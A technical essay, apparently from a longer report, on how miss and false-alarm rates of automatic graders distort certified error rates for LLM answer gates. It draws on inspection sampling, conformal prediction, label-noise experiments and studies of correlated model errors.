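The formula is much older than language models. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it for disease testing, where *r* is the share of people who are ill and *q* the share who test positive. Factories use it when inspectors check a sample of items to decide whether to accept the whole batch. *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025) calls *q* the "apparent" defectiveness and shows how it replaces *r* in the usual binomial calculation. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to model graders, translating a target for the true failure rate into the failure rate the grader would report.

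The formula is exact for any grader, even if its noise is not class-conditional, provided that *m* and *f* are averages over the accepted answers. A grader could miss 5% of wrong arithmetic answers and 60% of wrong history answers, and only the average would matter. The company needs to assume class-conditional noise when it takes *m* and *f* from a different set of answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model grader is rarely equally reliable everywhere, and estimates separate rates for answers it graded with different levels of confidence.

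### The false-alarm floor

At a true error rate of 1%, the observed error rate is *q* = 0.01(1 − *m*) + 0.99*f*, where *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point raises the observed rate by 0.99 points, while raising the miss rate by one point lowers it by only 0.01 points. False alarms matter more because 99 of every 100 accepted answers are correct and could be wrongly flagged. Only one is wrong and could be missed, so even a grader that misses every wrong answer lowers the observed rate by only one point.

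Kotz, Johnson and Rodriguez (1983) calculated a similar imbalance for factory lots in *Inspection Errors in Link Sampling*. In their scheme, inspectors examine 20 items from a lot of 100 and consult the results for neighboring lots when the outcome is unclear. With 5% of items defective and perfect inspection, a lot has a 95.7% chance of acceptance. If the inspectors miss a quarter of the defective items, the chance rises to 98.9%. If they instead classify one good item in ten as defective, it falls to 23.1%. With both kinds of error, it is 30.7%, so the missed defects offset little of the effect of misclassifying good items.

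The formula can also be written as

$$q = f + r\,(1-m-f).$$

The bracket is positive for any grader that rejects wrong answers more often than correct ones, so the observed rate cannot fall below the false-alarm rate, however good the AI system is. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 1.5% and the system never makes a mistake. The grader still marks about 15 of every 1,000 answers as wrong, and the Clopper-Pearson bound settles at 1.5% as the sample grows. The system can pass a 1% test only by chance, and that chance shrinks with larger samples. It has a 1.1% chance of passing with a sample of 299, where no answers can be marked wrong, and a 0.08% chance with a sample of 1,000, where at most four can be.

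Even false alarms rarer than 1% increase the number of accepted answers needed to pass, because they narrow the margin between the observed error rate and the target. With a perfect system and a perfect grader, 299 accepted answers are always enough. If the grader has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the same system needs about 900 for an even chance of passing, and at 0.9% it needs about 27,000.

On some well-known benchmarks, wrong reference answers alone would give a perfect model an observed error rate above 1%. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up parts of 15 benchmarks on which models already scored highly. One was MultiArith, a set of elementary arithmetic problems. They removed three faulty questions and found that three of the remaining 171 had wrong reference answers. After they corrected these, 16 of the 24 model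 versions they tested made no errors. Under the original references, those 16 would each have had three correct answers marked wrong, an observed error rate of 1.8%.

Vendrow and colleagues compared recorded errors before and after the cleaning on 14 of the benchmarks. Faulty labels or questions accounted for at least three quarters of the errors in eight benchmarks and less than half in the other six, including none in two sets of program-generated logic puzzles. The models date from early 2025. A stronger model makes fewer real errors, so these faults would probably account for a larger share of its recorded errors. The researchers inspected only questions on which at least one model disagreed with the reference answer, so they would have missed any wrong reference answer that every model reproduced.

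Datacurve reports a false-alarm rate of 1.1% for the DeepSWE tests, which is too high to certify a 1% target from the raw results. The rate it reports for the SWE-Bench Pro tests, 24%, is too high to certify even a 10% target.

Adding graders can raise the error rate measured for a perfect system. Suppose three graders each have a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and a miss rate of 20%, and err independently. If the company counts an answer as wrong when any grader rejects it, the miss rate falls to 0.8% but the false-alarm rate rises to 1.49%, so even a perfect system fails the 1% target. If it takes the majority verdict, the false-alarm rate is below 0.01% and the miss rate is 10.4%. Maisano and colleagues similarly conclude that, for factory inspectors, requiring unanimous approval is too severe unless inspection errors are very rare, while majority voting tolerates moderate error rates. Real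 graders share many of their mistakes, so a majority vote would help less than this calculation suggests.

### When the observed rate is too low

Subtracting the true rate from the observed rate leaves

$$q-r=(1-r)\,f-r\,m .$$

The observed error rate is too low, an optimistic bias, when *rm* is greater than (1 − *r*)*f*, meaning that misses outnumber false alarms. At a true error rate of 1%, this happens when the false-alarm rate is below 1/99 of the miss rate. For a grader that misses 20% of wrong answers, the bias is optimistic only if it rejects fewer than about 0.2% of correct ones, and for a grader that misses half, fewer than about 0.5%. If the false-alarm rate is above 1.01%, the bias is pessimistic whatever the miss rate.

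The direction of the bias depends on the system's true error rate, *r*, as well as on the grader. Misses and false alarms cancel when *r* = *f*/(*f* + *m*). The grader makes the system look worse than it is below that rate and better than it is above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives this break-even rate in terms of accuracy. In its example, a grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, so its errors cancel at a true error rate of 25%. With that grader, a system that is wrong 40% of the time would appear to be wrong 34% of the time, and a system that is wrong 1% of the time would appear to be wrong 10.6% of the time.

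An optimistic bias risks a false certificate when the true error rate is above 1% and the observed rate is below it. This requires a grader that rarely rejects correct answers and often accepts wrong ones, such as a short test suite or a model that makes the same mistakes as the system. If the true rate is 0.8% and the observed rate is 0.5%, the bound is too low, but the system still meets its target.

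### A good system refused and a bad one certified

Consider two systems with different graders, each with 10,000 accepted answers. The table gives the expected counts, rounded to whole answers.

| | Good system | Bad system |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 0.5% | 3% |
| Grader's miss rate | 20% | 80% |
| Grader's false-alarm rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| Wrong answers caught | 40 of 50 | 60 of 300 |
| Correct answers marked wrong | 199 of 9,950 | 19 of 9,700 |
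| Total marked wrong | 239 | 79 |
| Observed error rate | 2.39% | 0.79% |
| Upper bound at 95% confidence | 2.66% | 0.95% |
| Result at a 1% target | Refused | Certified |

The good system's true error rate is half the target, but its observed rate is almost five times its true rate because five of every six errors recorded for it are false alarms. The bad system is still certified with a true error rate three times the target, because its grader misses 240 wrong answers and adds only 19 false alarms.

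Experts could recheck only the answers marked wrong, since there are so few. This would remove false alarms but leave every miss in place, so the remaining bias could only make the error rate look too low. For the good system, experts would confirm 40 of the 239 marks, and the bound would fall to 0.52%, which meets the one-percent target. For the bad system, they would confirm 60 of the 79 marks, and the bound would also fall, from 0.95% to 0.74%.

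Here are some further combinations, with the decision the company would reach if it had enough labels.

| True error rate | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Observed error rate | Decision at a 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.60% | Certifies a good system |
| 0.5% | 50% | 1% | 1.25% | Refuses a good system |
| 2% | 60% | 0.1% | 0.90% | Certifies a bad system |
| 2% | 60% | 1% | 1.78% | Refuses a bad system |
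| 5% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.60% | Certifies a bad system |

An observed error rate of 0.60% can come from a system that is wrong 0.5% of the time or one that is wrong 5% of the time, and the labels alone are not enough to tell which. When the true rate is 2% and the miss rate is 60%, the company reaches the right decision only by accident, and only with the grader that raises more false alarms.

The formula can show how inaccurate the grader would have to be to overturn a published certificate near 1%. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for competition mathematics that releases an answer when repeated attempts at the problem agree with it. The exact binomial test certified the gate on all 15 data splits, at targets of both 1% and 1.5%. The labels come from automatic matching against reference answers, and an answer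 counts as correct if any of several stored or direct comparisons accepts it. Such a rule reduces false alarms but increases misses. On the paper's other benchmarks, one of the comparisons can accept a number within 2% of the reference, such as 99 when the reference is 100.

With the gates chosen for the 1.5% target, the matcher marked 44 of 10,504 released answers wrong across all the held-out test sets, an observed rate of 0.42%. If there were no false alarms, the matcher would have to miss about 72% of wrong answers for the true rate to reach 1.5%. A miss rate that high seems unlikely for short mathematical answers, so the gates probably meet the target on these problems. However, the held-out tests are weaker evidence than they look, because the same matcher labeled them and would have repeated any systematic misses.

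### The same graders at a ten-percent target

Feng and colleagues write the translated target as *f* + (1 − *m* − *f*)α, where α is the target for the true rate. This is the observed rate of a system whose true rate is exactly α. The table gives the translated target for three graders.

| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Observed rate when the true rate is 1% | Observed rate when the true rate is 10% |
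|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 2.78% | 9.80% |
| 50% | 5% | 5.45% | 9.50% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 0.40% | 2.18% |

The grader whose errors kept the good system from being certified at a 1% target is nearly unbiased at 10%. It still rejects 2% of correct answers, but that is small compared with the target, and the wrong answers it accepts offset most of the effect. A system with a true error rate of 5%, again half the target, would have an observed rate of 5.9%, and 1,000 accepted answers would normally be enough to certify it. Experience with looser targets is therefore a poor guide to a 1% target. The main simulation by Feng and colleagues, for example, uses a target of 25%.

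A looser target makes false alarms matter less, but not misses, because misses hide the same proportion of errors at any error rate. With a miss rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, a system that is wrong 30% of the time has an observed error rate of 6.1% and easily passes a test with a 10% target.

### More labels, more confidence in the wrong number

As the company's first example showed, more labels tighten the bound but don't reduce the grader's bias. For the bad system above, extra labels therefore make a false certificate more likely. The table uses the same grader throughout, and its last column gives the chance that the company issues a certificate for a 1% target.

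| Accepted answers | Typical number marked wrong | Upper bound for that number | Chance of a false certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 1.44% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 79 | 0.95% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 794 | 0.84% | Over 99.9% |

The method should limit the chance of a false certificate to 5%. With trusted labels it would, since a system with a true error rate of 3% almost never gets four or fewer errors in 1,000 answers. With this grader, the chance is already twice the limit at 1,000 answers, and a false certificate is practically certain at 100,000. A company that collects more of the same labels to be careful therefore makes a false certificate more likely. More labels also make the good system whose labels have a 2% false-alarm rate more certain to fail.

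Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated the same problem with ordinary confidence intervals. They used the grader with 10% false alarms and 30% misses, drew 1,000 graded answers at each of 21 true accuracies, and repeated this 10,000 times. Intervals computed from the grader's uncorrected verdicts should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time, but they almost never did, except at a few values. The two kinds of error cancel at an accuracy of 75%, so an uncorrected interval can be right near that point. Elsewhere, the company has to estimate the grader's two error rates from trusted labels and solve the formula for *r*.

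## When random label noise makes a certificate cautious and when noise makes it false

According to an influential argument from research on conformal prediction, label errors rarely endanger a statistical guarantee. Conformal prediction is closely related to the company's gate, but it gives the user a set of possible answers instead of releasing or withholding one. The set contains the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Statisticians call this probability the coverage of the sets. Some papers also use "coverage" for the acceptance rate, which is unrelated.

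*Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) argues that prediction sets keep their coverage "unless the noise distribution is adversarially designed", and that users should feel safe calibrating on noisy labels. This holds for random mistakes, which most experiments simulate, but not for a grader that overlooks wrong answers.

### Why random mistakes enlarge answer sets

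Suppose a model sorts images into classes. Conformal prediction gives each possible label a score, which is high when the label is implausible under the model. It first scores the recorded label of each of *n* calibration images. For a coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. The prediction set for a new image contains every label that scores at or below the threshold. With 999 calibration images and a 90% target, the threshold is the 900th lowest score.

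Now suppose an annotator mislabels 50 of the 999 images at random. The model usually gives a wrong label a low probability, so these 50 scores move toward the top of the list. If all of them land above the threshold, the 900th lowest score overall is also the 900th lowest among the 949 correctly labeled images. The sets then contain the true label about 95% of the time instead of 90%. They are larger and less informative, but they still meet the 90% guarantee.

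The general theorem compares *s*, the score of the true label, with *s̃*, the score of the recorded label. If

$$P(\tilde s\le t)\le P(s\le t)\quad\text{for every } t,$$

then sets calibrated on the recorded labels contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α. In words, the noise must make low scores rarer. Nobody can check this without knowing the true labels, so Einbinder and colleagues looked for kinds of noise that satisfy it. In classification, it is enough that the noise pulls the class probabilities for each image toward equal shares without changing their order, and that the sets contain the most likely classes. Replacing a fixed share of labels with classes drawn at random has this effect on the probabilities.

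They also tested the idea on real human errors using CIFAR-10H, which contains about 50 human votes for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. They took the majority vote as the truth and calibrated on the labels of a single annotator, who disagreed with the majority on about 5% of the images. Each of the 30 runs used 2,000 images for calibration and 8,000 for testing, with a target coverage of 90%. Calibrating on clean labels gave 90% coverage, and calibrating on the single annotator's labels gave about 93%. For one picture of a cat, the single annotator's labels enlarged the prediction set from "cat" to "cat or dog".

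This is good evidence that ordinary slips are harmless in such a task. However, CIFAR-10 has the same number of images of each class, so it contains no rare class whose members annotators could overlook. The 90% target also allows the sets to leave out wrong labels. At 99%, the sets could leave out at most 1% of the recorded labels. If 5% of those labels were wrong, the sets would have to include at least four of every five wrong labels, and many sets would be too large to be useful.

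The journal version, *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024), has a more cautious title and claim: the guarantee holds when the noise is "dispersive", meaning that it makes the labels vary more. The paper also extends the analysis to conformal risk control, which limits an average loss instead of the chance of leaving out the true label. Its main example is the false-negative rate, the share of objects in an image that the predicted set of labels omits.

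In one experiment, Einbinder and colleagues joined photographs in groups of four and calibrated on human labels, 40% of which were wrong. The false-negative rate measured against clean labels, averaged over 50 repetitions, stayed within every target they tried, even though the noise violated an assumption of their theorem.

That assumption matters for a company with a lenient grader. The theorem for images with several objects requires that noise never change the number of recorded objects. It therefore excludes annotators who overlook objects without mistakenly adding the same number of others. The theory of risk control also requires a loss that never rises as the sets grow. The error rate among accepted answers does not meet this condition, so these theorems do not cover the company's certificate.

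### Three experiments with random flips

Three groups tested noisy calibration labels on language models in 2026. Each group flipped a share of the labels at random, chose a new threshold, and measured the error rate against the original labels.

Salem and colleagues tested the model Qwen3-4B on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. They set a target error rate of 10% at 95% confidence and split the data at random 500 times. Flipping 10% of the labels reduced the acceptance rate from 84.9% to 8.5% and the share of splits that exceeded the target error rate from 11% to zero. They conclude that label noise makes the method "more conservative, not less safe". They present this as a test of their hierarchical method, but the noise-free figures match those for a plain single threshold. The hierarchical method accepted only 47.8% of answers on the same data.

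The noise-free violation rate of 11% is more than twice the promised 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute it to the small calibration set, but the Clopper-Pearson bound is valid for small samples. It is more likely that the procedure picks the loosest passing threshold out of 100 without correcting for the extra tests, and that chance errors in the test half push some splits over the limit. Flipping 1% of the labels reduced the violation rate to 6%, so a little noise partly made up for the missing correction.

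In *IntroConformal*, Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) filter the claims a model makes about an image, scoring each claim by the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether it is true. They calibrated on 400 photographs described by the model LLaVA-1.5, tested on 100 more, and averaged over 20 random draws of the noise. With 15% of the labels flipped, the share of responses that lost all their claims rose from 25% to 77%. Each threshold had to pass a test at a 10% target, but the guarantee is only 17% after allowing for up to 20,000 thresholds.

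*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies a gate to AI judges that choose the better of two responses. A verdict counts as correct if it matches a human preference. The experiments covered four judge models on three benchmarks, with 2,000 pairs from each benchmark, a 10% target and 500 random splits for every combination. SCOPE's guarantee holds only on average, and the method uses the threshold rule that Wang and colleagues showed can slightly miss its target.

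The table gives the share of answers, responses or verdicts that each gate still released. The last column gives the lowest and highest values across the 12 combinations.

| Labels flipped | Salem and colleagues | Atabuzzaman and colleagues | Badshah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.9% | 75.0% | 24.8–98.2% |
| 1% | 83.0% | not tested | not tested |
| 5% | 56.6% | 46.5% | 5.9–81.6% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 32.2% | 1.0–19.5% |
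| 15% | not tested | 22.9% | 0–1.9% |
| 20% | not tested | not tested | 0–0.4% |

The true error rate fell in all three experiments as the noise increased. It fell from 7.0% to 0.2% for Salem and colleagues and from 5.4% to below 0.1% for Atabuzzaman and colleagues.

With noisy labels, the gates' acceptance rates varied widely across splits, which the averages don't show. In the experiment by Salem and colleagues, the acceptance rate at 10% noise had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, twice its mean. The gate probably accepted almost nothing in most splits and a good deal in a few.

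### Why random flips were bound to be safe

The formula for the observed error rate predicts these results. If each label flips with probability ε, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are both ε. With a true error rate of *r*, the observed rate is

$$q=r+\varepsilon(1-2r).$$

As long as fewer than half of the accepted answers are wrong, the observed error rate *q* is higher than the true rate *r*. If more than half are wrong and ε is below one half, *q* is still above one half. So whenever the true rate exceeds a target of 1% or 10%, the observed rate does too, and a valid 95% test certifies the gate at most 5% of the time. Random flips therefore cannot cause more false certificates than the method already allows. The experiments were almost bound to confirm this, so their useful result is the number of answers lost.

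The formula also predicts how cautious a gate becomes. To reach an observed rate of α, the gate must have a true error rate of

$$r=\frac{\alpha-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

For a 10% target and 5% flips, the required true error rate is 5.6%. In the 12 combinations that Badshah and colleagues tested, the true error rate was between 4.6% and 5.6% at 5% flips, compared with 9.8–10.0% without noise. At 10% flips, the required true rate is zero and a gate can pass only by luck, because flipped labels alone would produce a measured error rate of 10%.

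The LLaVA gate seems to contradict this, since it still released 23% of responses when 15% of the labels were flipped, but Atabuzzaman and colleagues count errors differently. They include responses that lose all their claims in the average and give them an error rate of zero. With 77% of responses counted as error-free, flipping 15% of the labels adds only about 3.4 percentage points to the average. The company's certificate counts only accepted answers, so its observed error rate would be at least 15%. Counting only released responses would also raise the LLaVA gate's noise-free error rate from 5.4% to 7.2%.

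None of the three experiments tested a 1% target, where much less noise has the same effect. If 0.5% of the labels were flipped, the company's gate would need a true error rate of about 0.5% to pass. With 0.9% flipped, it would need 0.1%, and with 1% flipped, no gate could pass except by luck. In the experiment by Salem and colleagues, flipping 1% of the labels reduced acceptance by only two percentage points, so their finding that performance declines gradually depends on the 10% target. Even the better mathematics grader in the audit by Ballon and colleagues made about one visible error per 100 answers, so a company with a 1% target should expect random noise to keep its gate from passing.

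### When the noise hides wrong answers

Flipping labels at random among accepted answers produces almost only false alarms, because most accepted answers are correct. If 1% of 1,000 accepted answers are wrong, flipping 10% of the labels creates on average 99 false alarms (correct answers marked wrong) and one miss (a wrong answer marked correct). The experiments thus tested graders that are too strict and provide little evidence about graders that are too lenient.

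In the company's first example, the grader made nine misses and one false alarm, and the company certified a gate that had released 12 wrong answers. If the ten mistakes had fallen at random, almost all would have been false alarms. The grader would have marked about 22 answers wrong, the upper bound would have been 3.1%, and the company would have had to refuse the certificate. The outcome depends heavily on the direction of the mistakes, so the company cannot predict it from the grader's overall accuracy, which is 99% in both cases.

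Einbinder and colleagues found in simulations that label noise can raise or lower coverage, depending on how the labels are corrupted. They generated data with ten classes, corrupted 5% of the training and calibration labels in several ways, and ran 100 random splits with a 90% coverage target. When they replaced labels with other classes at random, the coverage of an ideal classifier rose to around 94%. Coverage decreased when they relabeled members of the rarest class as the most frequent class, moving on to the next rarest class when they needed more labels to reach 5%.

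This is the earlier mechanism in reverse. A model tends to assign the frequent class a high probability, so the frequent label usually gets a low score. Recording that label in place of a rare one lowers the calibration scores, which lowers the threshold. The sets become too small and tend to leave out the rare class.

Einbinder and colleagues call flips from a rare label to a frequent one "not uncommon in medical applications", where few cases are abnormal and annotators may record an abnormal case as normal. This fits poorly with their claim that only adversarial noise is dangerous, because a tired radiologist can make this mistake unintentionally. Among accepted answers, "wrong" is the rare label and "correct" the frequent one, so labeling a wrong answer correct is the same kind of flip.

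The SCOPE experiment would probably have ended differently with this kind of noise. On the benchmark MT-Bench, the largest judge, Llama-3.1-70B, disagreed with the human preference on 23.3% of pairs before any gate was applied. Suppose the calibration labels had marked a random half of those errors as correct and had marked no correct verdicts as errors. The observed error rate would be half the true one at every threshold. A rule that stops at an observed rate of about 10% would accept verdicts until the true rate reached about 20%, twice the target. The acceptance rate would also rise, so the gate would seem to the operator to work better than before.

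If a grader misses a fraction *m* of wrong answers and never marks a correct answer wrong, a certificate with a target error rate of α allows a true error rate of up to α/(1 − *m*). For a 1% target, the true rate can reach 2% if the grader misses half of the wrong answers, and 5% if it misses 80%.

Noise can also reduce variation in numerical labels. Einbinder and colleagues calibrated prediction intervals on simulated numbers after moving them up to halfway toward the average. The intervals were too narrow and contained the true value less often than promised. When the noise instead moved the numbers away from the average, the intervals were wider and met the promised rate. The company's grader is the opposite of dispersive, because its labels vary less than the true ones. It records 0.4% of accepted answers as wrong when 1.2% are.

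### No kind of noise is harmless for every score

Both versions of the paper also contain an impossibility result. For any noise that changes how often the labels occur, there is a score for which calibrating on noisy labels gives lower coverage than calibrating on clean labels.

The proof constructs such a score by assigning 0 to every label that the noise makes more common and 1 to all the others. The threshold is then either 0 or 1. It is 0 if enough of the recorded labels have a score of 0, which the noise makes more likely, and the sets then leave out every label with a score of 1.

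To illustrate the proof with the company's numbers, suppose it wants a set that contains the true verdict on an answer, "correct" or "wrong", 99% of the time. Its grader gives the verdict "correct" more often, so "correct" scores 0 and "wrong" scores 1. With 1,000 calibration answers, the threshold is the 991st lowest score. According to trusted labels, 988 answers are correct, so the 991st score is 1 and every set contains both verdicts, which is safe but useless. According to the grader, 996 answers are correct, so the 991st score is 0 and every set contains only "correct". If 1.2% of future answers are also wrong, these sets contain the true verdict 98.8% of the time, just below the 99% target.

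The theorem shows that coverage will be lower than with clean labels, but coverage may still meet the target. Enough noise can push it below the target, and Einbinder and colleagues add that the shortfall can be arbitrarily bad. The score in the proof is artificial because it ignores the image or question, but it is close to a realistic score for correctness labels. If a system is nearly always right, a sensible model will rate "correct" as the more plausible verdict for almost every accepted answer.

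For class-conditional noise, the journal version adds that calibration is safe for every possible mix of classes only if the noise never makes low scores more common within any true class. For correctness labels, this condition allows false alarms, which replace a low-scoring label with a high-scoring one, but no misses, which do the reverse. Quach and colleagues reached a similar requirement for their admission rule, and few graders meet it. An operator who knows the size of the noise can compensate with a stricter threshold, but Einbinder and colleagues warn that this size is hard to estimate.

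At a 1% target, however, false alarms can offset the misses, and random flips easily produce enough of them because they make the false-alarm rate equal to the miss rate.

### Bias that the test labels share

Atabuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment covers only symmetric noise. They write that systematic annotation bias might not raise the apparent error rate and could lead the procedure to choose a threshold that is too permissive.

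Their "true" labels could contain such bias. The labels for the photographs came from GPT-4o, whose judgments correlated well with those of human raters (an intraclass correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). But if GPT-4o tends to accept claims about objects that would be normal in a scene but are missing from the picture, such as a fork beside a plate, it would accept them in both the calibration and test photographs. The measured error rate would then stay low however many of these claims the gate released.

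For two other tasks in the paper, GPT-5.4 labeled the claims. One person reviewed 372 of the labels and agreed with 86%. The 14% disagreement rate is higher than the 10% target, but its effect on the gates depends on the kind of disagreement. The gates for these tasks could be well over their target if most of the disagreements were false claims that GPT-5.4 had accepted, but they would be safer than they appear if most were true claims that it had rejected.

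The same limitation applies to the other two experiments. Salem and colleagues used the same answer key for calibration and for measuring errors, and Badshah and colleagues used preferences from the same human sources for both. Adding random flips to the calibration half shows how a gate responds to the added noise, but it cannot reveal mistakes that were already in both halves.

To stress-test its own gate, a company could take a calibration set with trusted labels, mark half of the wrong answers as correct instead of flipping labels at random, choose the threshold again, and measure the error rate against the trusted labels. Relabeling a random half would show how much leniency the gate can tolerate. Relabeling the wrong answers with the highest confidence scores would be a harsher test, and perhaps a more realistic one, since the same answers may fool both the grader and the system.

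## Why accepted answers can hide the errors a grader misses

A grader can miss a much larger share of the wrong answers among accepted answers than among all answers, because the gate withholds wrong answers that look doubtful. Most of the wrong answers it releases look right, and a grader is more likely to pass those. A company that measures the grader's miss rate on all answers can therefore correct its certified error rate by far too little.

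### The selection effect in numbers

Suppose the company's system answers 10,000 questions and gets 1,000 of them wrong. The grader marks 200 of those 1,000 as correct, a miss rate of 20%. The gate releases 8,000 answers, including 100 wrong ones, and the grader misses 70 of those 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the grader never rejects a correct answer.

| | All answers | Withheld | Accepted |
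|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Wrong answers | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong answers the grader catches | 800 | 770 | 30 |
| Wrong answers the grader misses | 200 | 130 | 70 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 14% | 70% |

The gate cuts the error rate from 10% to 1.25%. It withholds 96% of the wrong answers the grader catches, but only 65% of those the grader misses.

Suppose a company's grader marks 30 of 8,000 accepted answers as wrong, which gives a Clopper-Pearson upper bound of 0.51% on the rate of marked errors. The grader catches 80% of wrong answers overall, so the company divides the bound by 0.8, gets 0.64%, and certifies that the error rate is below 1%. The true error rate is 1.25%. The grader catches only 30% of the wrong answers among those accepted, so the company should have divided by 0.3. That would have given a bound of 1.7%, and the company would have refused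 the certificate.

Write *m* for the miss rate among all answers and *m*ₐ for the miss rate among accepted answers. Then

$$m_a = m\cdot\frac{P(\text{released}\mid\text{wrong and missed})}{P(\text{released}\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

In the example, the gate releases 35% of the wrong answers that the grader misses but only 10% of all wrong answers, so the grader's miss rate is 3.5 times as high among released wrong answers as among all wrong answers. The two rates would be equal only if the gate released missed wrong answers as often as the ones the grader catches.

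If the label noise were class-conditional, the grader would be equally likely to miss any wrong answer, so its miss rate would be the same on both sides of the gate. Here, the grader misses 14% of the wrong answers that the gate withholds and 70% of those it accepts. The difference could also run the other way. If the gate checked answers against a database that the grader cannot access, it might withhold mostly the errors that the grader misses.

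The gate can change the false-alarm rate too. Correct answers that look right are probably easy to grade, so false alarms may be rarer among accepted answers, leaving fewer to offset the misses. Ilia and Aziz compared human and automatic grades across seven kinds of confidence score, and found that a grader's false alarms and misses can occur at quite different confidence levels. They conclude that grading errors and selection errors are usually not independent, so researchers need to validate a grader in the selective setting where they will use it.

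The company therefore has to measure the grader's errors on accepted answers, at the threshold it has chosen. Experts label a random sample of these answers, including those the grader marked correct, and count the grader's mistakes. The company has to repeat the measurement if it changes the threshold, the answering model or the grader, because each change can alter which wrong answers are accepted. In the example, a sample of 800 accepted answers would contain only about ten wrong ones, so experts have to label many answers to get even a rough estimate of the miss rate.

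Shen and colleagues estimate separate error rates for different levels of *grader* confidence, but this is only a partial substitute. Their method reduced the mean squared error of failure-rate estimates by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. However, the company's gate selects answers by the answering system's confidence, and a grader can have the same confidence when grading two wrong answers even if the system was confident in only one of them.

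### Confident errors

Many gates treat an answer as reliable if the model repeats it when asked again. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that this approach cannot catch. They took a model's main answer to each question, sampled 15 more, and called an error "self-consistent" if all 16 answers were wrong in the same way. They tested how well several confidence scores separated these errors from correct answers, using four models and two sets of trivia and science questions.

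They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy, the score that Dong and Shinnou use, reached 0.82–0.92 for errors that varied between samples but only 0.36–0.54 for self-consistent errors. A gate based on this score would withhold most of the varying errors and release most of the self-consistent ones. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so as models grow, a larger share of their errors is the kind that such a gate releases.

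A grader may still catch these errors if it is a different model. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues also improved detection by adding a second model's internal signals. But a grader can accept a wrong answer that it would not have produced itself, so 9.6% is not an estimate of its miss rate.

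Graders seem to have particular trouble catching strong models' mistakes. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), strong models tend to carry an early mistake consistently through a solution, so graders often accept a well-structured but wrong answer. Weak models more often contradict themselves, which makes their errors easier to spot.

*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking individual steps in difficult mathematical solutions, found a similar pattern. All three model graders caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models tested, more easily than errors by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini also accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's. Both Gemini and GPT-5 caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's misses on its own work may reflect favoritism, but some of those errors may also have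 been hard to see.

### How often models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had built them.

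Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This key made less accurate models look better than they were, particularly those from the same provider, because it counted shared wrong answers as correct. Suppose such a grader is wrong on half the questions that the company's system gets wrong. If the two choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the grader's miss rate is 30%.

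A more direct measurement comes from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims from five datasets. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

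The same formula applies to a gate and a grader. In the company's example, the gate releases 10% of wrong answers and the grader passes 20%. If their errors were independent, 2% of wrong answers would get past both, but 7% do, a correlation of about 0.42. The table shows the results at other correlations, assuming the gate still releases 100 wrong answers among 8,000 and the company still corrects for a 20% miss rate.

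| Correlation between gate and grader errors | Wrong accepted answers the grader misses | Corrected upper bound | Decision at a 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 of 100 | 1.50% | Refused |
| 0.10 | 32 of 100 | 1.30% | Refused |
| 0.25 | 50 of 100 | 0.99% | Falsely certified |
| 0.42 | 70 of 100 | 0.64% | Falsely certified |

Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between the models' written verdicts, which would be just enough to produce a false certificate here. The comparison is rough because they measured two models judging fixed claims, not a gate and a grader. They suspect that errors are more correlated when one model judges text that another wrote.

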